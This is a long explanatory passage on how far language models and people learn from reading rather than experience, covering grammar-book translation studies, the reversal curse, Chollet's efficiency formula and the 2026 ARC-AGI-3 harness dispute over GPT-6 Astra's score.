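People may share this apparent failure to learn from explanation, although they are supposed to be good at it. Shaw and colleagues also tested a linguist, who translated 102 sentences into Kanuri, an African language with about 9.7 million speakers, using a dictionary and a 373-page grammar. This was hard work, because he had to analyse each English sentence, look up the words and then search the grammar for the relevant sections. He scored 19.3 on chrF, while GPT-4.1 scored 17.7 with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and only the grammar's example sentences.

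The researchers also had people compare the translations with those of native speakers. On a scale where 100 means the judges could not tell the difference in meaning, the linguist got 27, the model with the whole grammar 21, and the model with the examples 29. These differences are within the margin of error, and one linguist is a small sample. Still, the linguist did not do measurably better with the book than the model did. Linguists write reference grammars to describe a language for other linguists, so the book may be a poor way for anyone to learn the language.

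Experiments with invented languages can show more directly whether a model can use an explanation. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, disguised French and Latin with ciphers that kept the grammar regular but made the words unrecognisable. They gave GPT-4o-mini the dictionary entries it needed, plus either example sentences or a full grammar passage containing the same examples and an explanation. When the model had to form plural nouns, reasoning step by step, it got 15 per cent right with the examples and 66 per cent with the full passage, so it did learn from the explanation. But its accuracy fell to 3 per cent when feminine adjectives were added, and to almost zero with more complex sentences.

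Petty and colleagues generated pairs of artificial languages from formal rules, then gave GPT-5 the rules and a sentence to translate, but no examples. One rule might put the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, while others paired up the vocabulary. With very small grammars and short sentences, GPT-5 translated almost perfectly, and it did equally well with three different word orders. Its accuracy fell sharply as the number of rules rose towards the several thousand that a human language would need. It often recalled the wrong word, made one up or left one untranslated.

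These results are fairly consistent. A model can follow an explanation if the rule is simple and the prompt contains little else, but with a long grammar it has to find and combine many rules at once. People find that difficult too, though they can take notes and look things up again.

Models can get better at using reference material with practice. Šnajdr and colleagues trained a small model on several little-known languages. The prompts always included dictionary entries and example sentences, and often grammar passages. One copy learnt to imitate correct translations, while another learnt by trial and reward, earning more for translations with higher chrF scores. The researchers then tested both copies on five languages unrelated to any in the training.

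| Model | Languages it trained on | Five unrelated languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 34 | 18 |
| After imitating translations | 60 | 9 |
| After trial and reward | 52 | 27 |

Training by imitation produced the better translator of familiar languages but left the model worse than before at using the prompt to translate new ones. Training by trial and reward taught the model a skill it could apply to new languages, though it still made little use of grammar. When the researchers repeated the training and the Kalamang test without the grammar passages, the score for translating into Kalamang dropped by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 without example sentences and 8.4 without the dictionary.

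### In the prompt or in the weights

In all these tests the text was in the prompt, so the model could consult it while answering. When a model has only trained on a text, it must answer from its weights.

The clearest demonstration of the difference is the "reversal curse", which Berglund, Tong and colleagues named in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They invented celebrities and trained models on sentences stating, for example, that Daphne Barrington is the director of a film called "A Journey Through Time" (*Delving into the Reversal Curse*, 2024). When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one. Berglund and colleagues found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 was right 79 per cent of the time when asked to name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, but only 33 per cent of the time when given the parent's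 name and asked for the celebrity child.

The way models train explains much of this. They learn to predict the next word from the words before it, so training on a sentence that begins with Daphne Barrington makes the film's title more likely after her name, but doesn't make her name more likely after the title. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) supports this explanation. On one reversal task, the model GLM, which learns by filling in gaps in a text, got about 80 per cent right, while Llama, which predicts the next word, got none. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) note in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare and may appear in only one direction. Training on reversed text as well helps a great deal.

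*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared training Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents with putting the same documents in its prompt. When sentences about invented celebrities were in the prompt, the model answered reversed questions almost perfectly. After ordinary training on the same sentences, it got almost none right.

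They also tested simple logic with made-up words. For example, if all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, then all troff are yomp. The model was much better at drawing these conclusions when the statements were in its prompt than after training on them. The prompt had a smaller advantage in a larger invented world of 110 categories, where related facts supported one another and even ordinary training produced some correct reversals. Neither method did well on categories for which the documents gave only one fact.

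Lampinen and colleagues narrowed the gap by putting the documents in the prompt, asking a model to write down what followed from them, and adding these conclusions to the training text. After training on the larger set, the model did about as well as it had with the documents in its prompt, and sometimes better. A student does something similar when working out what a chapter implies. The rigidity of ordinary training therefore depends partly on what the training text includes, though generating and training on the extra conclusions takes more computing power.

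The same problem may help explain why models need so much text in pretraining. If a model learns a fact mostly in the form in which it appears, its training text must state the fact in many forms. The model can use text in a prompt more flexibly, but it loses that text when the conversation ends.

Training a model on text generated from a grammar book doesn't guarantee that it will translate well either. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) used grammar books to generate practice sentences, then trained translation models on those sentences. When a sentence contained unfamiliar words, the best Kalamang model repeated other words from the sentence or inserted unrelated content.

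### What blind people know about colour

People blind from birth know about colour only from what others say and write, and from what they work out for themselves. John Locke thought they could not really understand it, and told of a studious blind man who concluded that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet.

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues tested this idea in *Shared Understanding of Color Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2021). Blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But the two groups had much the same understanding of why things have the colours they do. Both judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. A banana's colour comes from its nature and a stop sign's colour has a purpose, while a car can be any colour the buyer likes. Blind and sighted people also made similar predictions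 about unfamiliar objects and explained them similarly.

Surprisingly, language seems to convey a theory of this kind more easily than simple facts. An earlier experiment by Kim, Elli and Bedny, *Knowledge of Animal Appearance Among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), also supports this. Blind and sighted adults largely agreed about the size, shape and skin texture of animals but not about their colour, although sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words. If blind people had simply memorised descriptions, they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer much of what they know from an animal's type and habitat. Someone who knows that an animal is a bird can infer that it has feathers, but not that it is red.

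People can also know a fact about colour without using it as sighted people do. In *Effect of Congenital Blindness on the Semantic Representation of Some Everyday Concepts*, Connolly, Gleitman and Thompson-Schill (2007) gave people sets of three items and asked which was the odd one out. Colour influenced sighted people's choices among fruits and vegetables but had no detectable influence on blind people's choices, even among those who knew the colours.

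These studies are good evidence that a learner can understand something about the physical world from words, but weaker evidence that words are enough. Blind people know from touch what objects, surfaces and animals are, and they can connect what they hear about colour to that knowledge. A model trained only on text has nothing comparable to start from.

### Reading the manual first

Researchers can use video games to compare reading with practice, because a player's score shows how much each has helped. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues asked people to play Frostbite, an igloo-building game on which DQN had scored poorly. Before playing, some people read instructions from the game's manual, some watched someone else play, and others had no help. Those who had read or watched did better at the start.

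A player who has been told that jumping on a white ice floe adds a block to the igloo doesn't have to discover this by accident. But players can't learn from instructions exactly when to press the button as a floe drifts past, so everyone still had to practise.

Machines can benefit from manuals in the same way. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (Branavan, Silver and Barzilay, 2011) describes a program that played the strategy game Civilization II with guidance from its official manual. Nobody told the program what the sentences meant. It learnt from the results of its games which ones were relevant to a situation. It won over 78 per cent of games against the game's built-in computer player, 27 percentage points more than a version that did not use language.

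Wu, Fan and colleagues did something similar for Atari games in *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023). A language model extracted advice from the manual, and the learning agent received extra rewards when it touched objects that the manual described as good. This helped most in games where ordinary rewards are rare. In both projects, the agent still needed trial and error, but the manual reduced how much.

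### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished "knowing how" to do something from "knowing that" something is true. Knowing how to play chess is an ability, and Ryle argued that no quantity of facts, such as the fact that a bishop moves diagonally, adds up to it. A boy may recite every rule and still play badly, while another may learn by watching, without ever hearing the rules.

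Ryle also argued that the opposite view, that a person must consider the right rule before they can act intelligently, leads to an infinite regress. A person can also consider rules intelligently or stupidly, since they might pick an irrelevant one. To do it intelligently, they would first have to consider another rule about which rule to consider, and so on for ever. At some point, the person must simply be able to do the right thing. GPT-5's errors with large grammars illustrate the point, because the prompt contained every rule it needed, but it still had to find and apply them.

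Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued against Ryle in *Knowing How* (2001) that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of moving is a way for you to ride one. But you must know this fact in a practical way, which reading a description may not give you. Their dispute with Ryle is therefore about what to call the ability, and it makes little difference to what a handbook can teach.

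Frank Jackson made a similar argument about colour. He imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. When she sees red for the first time, she seems to learn something. David Lewis replied that she gains no new fact, only a kind of know-how, the ability to recognise, remember and imagine red.

### The case for learning from experience

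David Silver, who helped build the manual-reading program and later led the work on AlphaGo, has since argued that AI needs to rely much more on experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect systems that learn mainly from human text to run into limits, because developers have already used most of the best text and because a system that imitates people cannot go far beyond what people know. They propose agents that act in the world over long periods and learn from the consequences.

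The consequences of an agent's actions can show that everyone was wrong. Silver and Sutton imagine a language model trained on the ideas of an earlier century. It might explain the world in terms of Newton's mechanics, and reasoning further in those terms would not lead it to quantum mechanics. It would need to make predictions, test them in experiments and see them fail. They make a similar point about rewards. An agent learns to write cake recipes that look good if a person judges them by reading them, but it can learn what tastes good if someone bakes the cake and eats it.

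Their own example also shows how much reading can contribute. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then generated about a hundred million more from experience, by trying to prove statements and having a program check the results.

The usual reply is that people don't learn most of what they know from their own experience either. Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), describes the explorers Burke and Wills, who died in the Australian interior in 1861. The Aboriginal people there lived partly on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases are toxic unless prepared properly. The explorers ate large amounts without using the local method and grew weaker. They handled the food every day and had every reason to learn how to prepare it, but they learned too slowly from experience alone.

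This is a strong objection to the idea that only first-hand experience produces real competence, but a weaker defence of reading. The people who knew how to prepare nardoo had learnt largely by watching and helping, with someone to correct them. Much of human culture is passed on this way, and the text that models train on contains only the part that somebody wrote down.

### What people and machines can learn by reading

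Written records can leave out essential knowledge. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, the TEA laser. The scientists were experts and the designs were in print, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already made one. Some of the knowledge they needed was the sort that nobody thinks to write down, such as how long a particular wire should be.

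Collins himself later showed how much a person can learn about a field by talking to its specialists. After years of talking to physicists who study gravitational waves, he answered a set of written questions about their field, and so did one of the physicists. Nine specialists then compared the answers, in a small version of Turing's imitation game. Seven could not tell which were Collins's, and the other two took him for the physicist. The result is good evidence that he understood the field as its members talk about it. It is no evidence that he could do their experiments, and he could not have built or run a detector.

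Reading helps a learner most when the text states the relevant rule and the learner already has the abilities to apply it. Reading can help blind adults predict which objects will share a colour, give a new Frostbite player the right goal, and let a model form plurals in a language it wasn't trained on. But it does not enable a blind person to pick out the red cup, and the player still has to learn to time the jumps. The laser builders had the skills they needed, but the text left out important details.

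The line between theory and practice is different for a machine, because some of its practical work consists entirely of text. For a person, knowing the rules of a programming language is theory and writing a working program is practice. A model can do both in writing, and a computer can run the program to check it. The model's success at programming is therefore evidence of practical skill, while its answers to questions about lasers are evidence of the kind of understanding that Collins had of gravitational waves.

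## ARC-AGI: a test built to measure learning efficiency

ARC-AGI consists of puzzles and games that contain no words and come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules from a few examples or by trial and error. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, together with a definition of intelligence as learning efficiency. Two harder versions followed. In September 2026, OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the third, though people still argue about the conditions of the test.

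### Chollet's formula

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) argued that developers can reach any level of skill at a task by building in knowledge or supplying enough training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general abilities to learn it. Skill at chess is therefore a good sign of intelligence in a person, but not necessarily in a program like Deep Blue. Chollet concluded that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if it consists of learning a broad range of new skills.

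He therefore measured intelligence by the efficiency of learning, with more credit for tasks that demand more generalisation. For a system that has to reach a set level of skill at each task, and with some of his subscripts left out, the formula is

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

- The scope is the set of tasks $T$ over which the tester wants to measure intelligence.
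- $\theta_T$ is the required level of skill at a task, and $\omega_T$ is a weight that puts different tasks on a common scale and reflects how much the tester values each.
- $C$ is a curriculum, meaning a course of experience and feedback that brings the system up to the required level, and $p_C$ is its probability. A task that the system never masters has no such curriculum and adds nothing.
- $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, $P$ is priors and $E$ is experience.

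The last three are amounts of information. Let $S$ be the shortest program that does the task at the required level, and $H(S)$ its length in bits. $H(S \mid Y)$ is the number of bits still needed by someone who already has $Y$. Then

$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid \text{system}_0)}{H(S)}$$

$$E = \frac{1}{H(S)}\sum_t \big[H(S \mid \text{system}_t) - H(S \mid \text{system}_t, \text{data}_t)\big]$$

$$GD = \frac{H(S \mid \text{training solution}, \text{system}_0)}{H(S)}$$

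Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts. Experience is the total of what each new piece of data adds to the solution beyond what the system has at that moment, so repeated information counts again only if the system has forgotten it. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution to the test that is found in neither the system's initial state nor the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. If that program would also pass the test, the difficulty is zero.

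Suppose three systems reach the same skill at a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. The figures are invented, the weight and skill level are both 1, and each system has only one curriculum. A quick learner starts with 100 bits of the solution, gets 300 from practice and works out the other 600. A slow learner also starts with 100 bits but needs to see the same evidence ten times before learning anything from it. Developers built 900 bits into a third system, which gets 50 from practice and works out the other 50.

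| System | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Prepared system | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A performance test would not distinguish the quick learner from the prepared system, but the quick learner scores nearly 30 times as high on learning efficiency. If the scope included a second task that the quick learner never mastered, its average would fall to 0.75.

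Nobody can calculate these scores for a real system. As with Legg and Hutter's formula, no procedure finds the shortest program in every case, and nobody can write even a reasonably short one for driving or conversation. Priors are especially hard to estimate, because a tester would have to know how much of the solution is already in a brain or in a network's weights. The tester also partly chooses the weights used in the scores and the probabilities of curricula. A tester can measure only the skill reached and some crude count of experience, such as examples or hours.

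The definition counts all the experience a learner needs to reach the required level, however unevenly its skill grows. So strictly it doesn't assume a constant learning rate, although critics object that it does. But the choice of level can change which learner ranks as more efficient. If one learner takes 10 hours to reach 80 per cent and 1,000 to reach 95, and another takes 50 and 200, the first is more efficient at 80 per cent and the second at 95. Language models are an extreme case of uneven learning, because they learn very slowly in pretraining but can then learn very quickly from a prompt.

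### Coloured grids

Chollet's test tries to equalize the priors of people and machines so that they don't have to be measured. Its tasks rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic notions people have from a very early age, such as that objects hold together and that a shape has an inside and an outside. If a task needs nothing else, in theory a machine gains no advantage from training on text from the internet.

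Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new input grid and must produce the output with every cell correct. In one puzzle from the public training set, the input grids have green lines on a black background. Some of the lines form closed loops, and in the output grids the black cells inside those loops turn yellow.

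People find ARC-AGI puzzles easy. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), they take about 30 seconds on an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 on one from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which runs the tests and competitions. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), gives scores of 97 and 98 per cent for two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people solved. This shows that people can solve the puzzles without training, but not how well a typical person would score.

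Machines took five years to make much progress on the first version and less than two on the second:

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Winner of the first competition | about 20% | | |
| 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | | |
| March 2025 | Language models without step-by-step reasoning | | 0% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | 9.9% | $0.73 |
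| August 2025 | Grok 4 | about 68% | about 16% | $2 to $4 |
| December 2025 | Competition winner, NVARC | | 24% | $0.20 |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with software that refines its answers | | 54% | $30 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | |

The 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025), its review of that year's results and The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*. The 2026 figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *Results*. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) compared 82 approaches, and its central finding was how much performance fell from one version of the test to the next. The best models have since recovered nearly all of that loss, at least on the second version.

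The foundation doubts that all of this progress reflects fluid ability. It writes that no previously learnt heuristics help with ARC-AGI-1, but it also describes how a developer could defeat the test through practice. A model generates new puzzles and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of repetitions, the model has covered so many of the possible puzzles that a "new" one is close to something it has already done. The foundation believes this has happened to both versions, by accident or design. One piece of evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated the numbers in a grid into the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours.

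### Solvers that can do nothing else

Some systems do fairly well on the puzzles without any claim to general intelligence. The program that won the 2020 ARC competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In Chollet's terms, its developers supplied most of the priors, and the program hardly learnt anything.

Later solvers learn more, though their networks are tiny. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network of 7 million weights that improves its answer over repeated passes. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 after training on the public puzzles and many altered copies of them. Liao and Gu's *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025) describes an even smaller network, with 76,000 weights, that trained only on the puzzle it was solving by searching for the most compact description of the examples. It solved 20 per cent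 of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

These results count against the idea that only a general intelligence can solve such puzzles, since none of these programs can do anything else. They also weaken a common objection to language models' scores, that success must come from enormous pretraining. Liao and Gu's network was not trained on any earlier puzzles, so a well-designed network can find a fifth of the answers from the examples alone.

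*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) argues that ARC puzzles should be treated as visual problems. Language models usually receive a grid as a string of numbers, in which a cell and the one directly below it may be 30 numbers apart. Hu and colleagues instead trained an image-processing network from scratch on the grids as pictures, and it scored 60.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. If they are right, the low scores of early language models partly reflected the difficulty of seeing shapes in a list of numbers. A blind person who had the grids read aloud would also do badly, but not because of poor reasoning. However, the network had built-in assumptions about two-dimensional space and had practised on ARC puzzles, so its score doesn't show that the puzzles require only vision.

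A moderate ARC-AGI score is weak evidence of generality, because narrow systems get such scores too. A high score is stronger evidence if the model can also translate and write programs, and wasn't trained on millions of similar puzzles.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. In the public game ls20, the player moves a small block through a map with walls. A symbol at the edge of the screen has to match the one on an exit, certain tiles change the symbol, and every move uses some of a limited supply of energy. Nobody tells the player any of this, including that there is an exit to reach.

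Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and works as a tutorial, and later ones require players to combine what they have learnt. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so players cannot rely on much of the prior knowledge they usually bring to a video game. The designers also had a player make up to a million random moves to check that luck would not get it past the first level.

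Solving a level is not enough for full marks. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring at launch:

$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the machine took and $h$ is the number taken by the reference player, the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. A machine that needs 100 actions where the reference player needed 10 scores 1 per cent. Later levels carry more weight, and a machine gains nothing by using fewer actions than the reference player. A total of 62.7 per cent could mean that a machine finished every level with 26 per cent more actions than the reference player, or that it matched the reference player on many levels and failed the rest.

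When the foundation says that people can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that each game was solved by some people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used the foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. A machine could therefore play as well as an ordinary person while scoring far below 100 per cent.

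| Date, 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
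| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

The GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. When the foundation revised its paper in April, the best launch score became 0.5 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.6. The results page does not list a harness for the October and November scores, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* allows either of the two harnesses. These scores probably come from the Provider Adapter or something like it, since the results page also lists GPT-6 at 99.95 per cent.

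A model can score well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and still score poorly on the games of ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October scored 78.1 and 5.8 per cent on the same tests. Models like these can infer a rule from examples that someone else has chosen, but they do very badly when they have to choose what to try.

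### What the two harnesses keep

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The dispute over Astra's score began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly. The official harness at the time threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

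OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, replaced old material with a summary when the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while Sol produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but both settings are features it sells to any developer and uses in its own products.

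Chollet accepted much of this. As The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings open to every user. The distinction matters because a model's success can be largely the work of whoever wrote the harness, as it was in an earlier experiment with Duke University. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game with a harness that people had written by hand for that game, but zero on an unfamiliar one.

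The ARC Prize Foundation ran both kinds of test on Astra and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read, and uses compaction for long games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
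|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Standard runs were cheaper when Astra reasoned more per move, because it needed fewer moves. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with reasoning effort set to none.

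The Provider Adapter is closer to how people play. A person playing ls20 remembers why they made the last move without relying on a note. Human memory also keeps the gist of earlier events and loses the detail, roughly as compaction does. A tester who wants to know whether a machine learns as efficiently as people should let it remember what it was thinking. The Standard harness measures how well a model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. It is also the fairer way to compare models from different companies, because their memory features vary.

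On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and Sol 7.8. Headlines instead compared Sol's 7.8 with the 99.9 per cent that Astra scored on a harness with memory. Sol reached 38.3 per cent with similar settings, but that is only roughly comparable with Astra's 99.9 because Sol played the public games and Astra played a set that the foundation does not publish. Most of the improvement remains in both comparisons, so better memory between moves can't be the whole explanation.

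### The "AGI era" and the corrections

When Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and TNW reports that the company based the claim on the 99.9 per cent score. That is an odd basis, because OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and playing a game like ls20 has no economic value.

The foundation has a definition that suits the test much better, under which a system is AGI if it can "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Yet it declined to call Astra AGI. It said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and repeated this in September while calling Astra a step change in what models can do. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic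 of language models, also disputed that Astra is AGI.

OpenAI then changed five figures in its published launch post, according to TNW, which relies on a comparison of archived copies by the magazine Fortune. Astra's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back. The reported score of a rival, Claude Fable 5.1, on a mathematics test went from 87.8 per cent to 78 and finally to 83. A draft that OpenAI had sent to journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6 per cent, while the published post gave 99.99.

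None of this changes the foundation's results. Its table lists 98.6 per cent at maximum effort and 99.9 at high effort, so OpenAI may have replaced one run with a better one. The difference is trivial for ARC-AGI-3, but the revisions are a better reason for caution about the figures that only OpenAI has measured.

### The case that Astra passed

Astra learnt to play games it had not seen before, from a set chosen to keep them out of its training. In the Provider Adapter runs, it used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. That median includes only people who finished the level, which sets a higher bar for Astra than a median of all testers would. A system that tried moves at random or searched blindly could not come close to this result.

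The way Astra played also looks like learning. The foundation found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July, when it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. Since then Google and Anthropic models have also scored above 97 per cent, so the result doesn't depend on one company's method.

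The foundation considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a machine matches human action efficiency on games it sees for the first time. The foundation says Astra has done this. Anyone who said in March that language models could never learn an unfamiliar game as quickly as a person was wrong, at least about games of this kind.

### What an action count leaves out

Chollet's formula divides by priors and experience, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions inside the game. Pretraining on more text than anyone could read does not lower a system's score, and neither does any amount of thinking between moves. The Atari 100k test similarly counted two hours of real play but did not count hundreds of hours of imagined practice.

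Astra's best run cost $18,817, which gives some idea of how much thinking it did. That is at least $139 a game, since there were only 135 games in total. Human wages are a fairer comparison than the foundation's estimate that a tester's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game, because a company's price covers far more than electricity. The testers attempted about nine games in 90 minutes, so at $30 an hour each game would cost about $5. A person is therefore much cheaper at present, though prices for a given level of AI performance have tended to fall quickly.

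The foundation would reply to the point about pretraining that knowledge of tax law or French is no use in a game about coloured blocks. That is reasonable. The useful priors would come from playing thousands of other games about coloured blocks, and only OpenAI can say whether Astra had done so.

### Had the models practised?

The foundation previewed the format of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025 and published 25 demonstration games. Any developer could build similar games and train a model on them, rewarding it for exploring, finding rules and correcting its mistakes. This training wouldn't require the secret games, but nobody has shown that OpenAI or Anthropic did it.

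The best evidence on the question comes from Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning that The Decoder describes in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically level with Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game built from common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it can't have learned them by playing. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8.

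Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't identify what Anthropic used for training. He tested one model on one private benchmark, and Astra's much higher scores may have a different explanation. Still, when a model recognises a game's rules at sight, its performance shows the value of its prior knowledge.

The designers tried to make every game different. They checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions put end to end. If it could, the games were probably too similar. This is a sensible way to apply Chollet's idea of program length, but the threshold is very lenient. Suppose two games each need a 500-line solution and 450 of the lines are the same. A program for both needs 550 lines, which is only 45 per cent shorter than 1,000, so the pair passes. If every program were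 as short as possible, a program for both games could never be shorter than the longer of the two solutions, so only games with essentially the same solution would fail. The designers also reviewed each concept by eye, so the games may differ much more than this check requires. But the check itself can't rule out that practice on some of these games gives a large advantage on the others.

### Worlds that keep their rules

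The games are also unusually easy to model. The foundation acknowledges that they have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. One try is often enough to learn what a tile does, because it does the same thing every time in the same situation.

If one lever opens a door 60 per cent of the time and another opens it 40 per cent of the time, someone who doesn't know which lever they have needs about 37 pulls on average before the odds reach 20 to 1. A driver judging whether another car will give way, or a manager wondering whether a new procedure has helped, has similarly noisy evidence and usually can't undo their actions. Astra is very good at writing down exact rules and planning with them, but that strategy is less complete in these situations.

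Independent tests of broader work showed a smaller change. The testing company Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many kinds of task. That matched the model Astra replaced and was five points below Claude Fable 5.1. The company later rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first in the 7 September version. Astra was therefore among the strongest models available, but its huge lead over earlier models on ARC-AGI-3 did not extend to all other work. If learning efficiency were a single quantity that improved all work equally, one would expect scores on the two kinds of test to rise together more closely.

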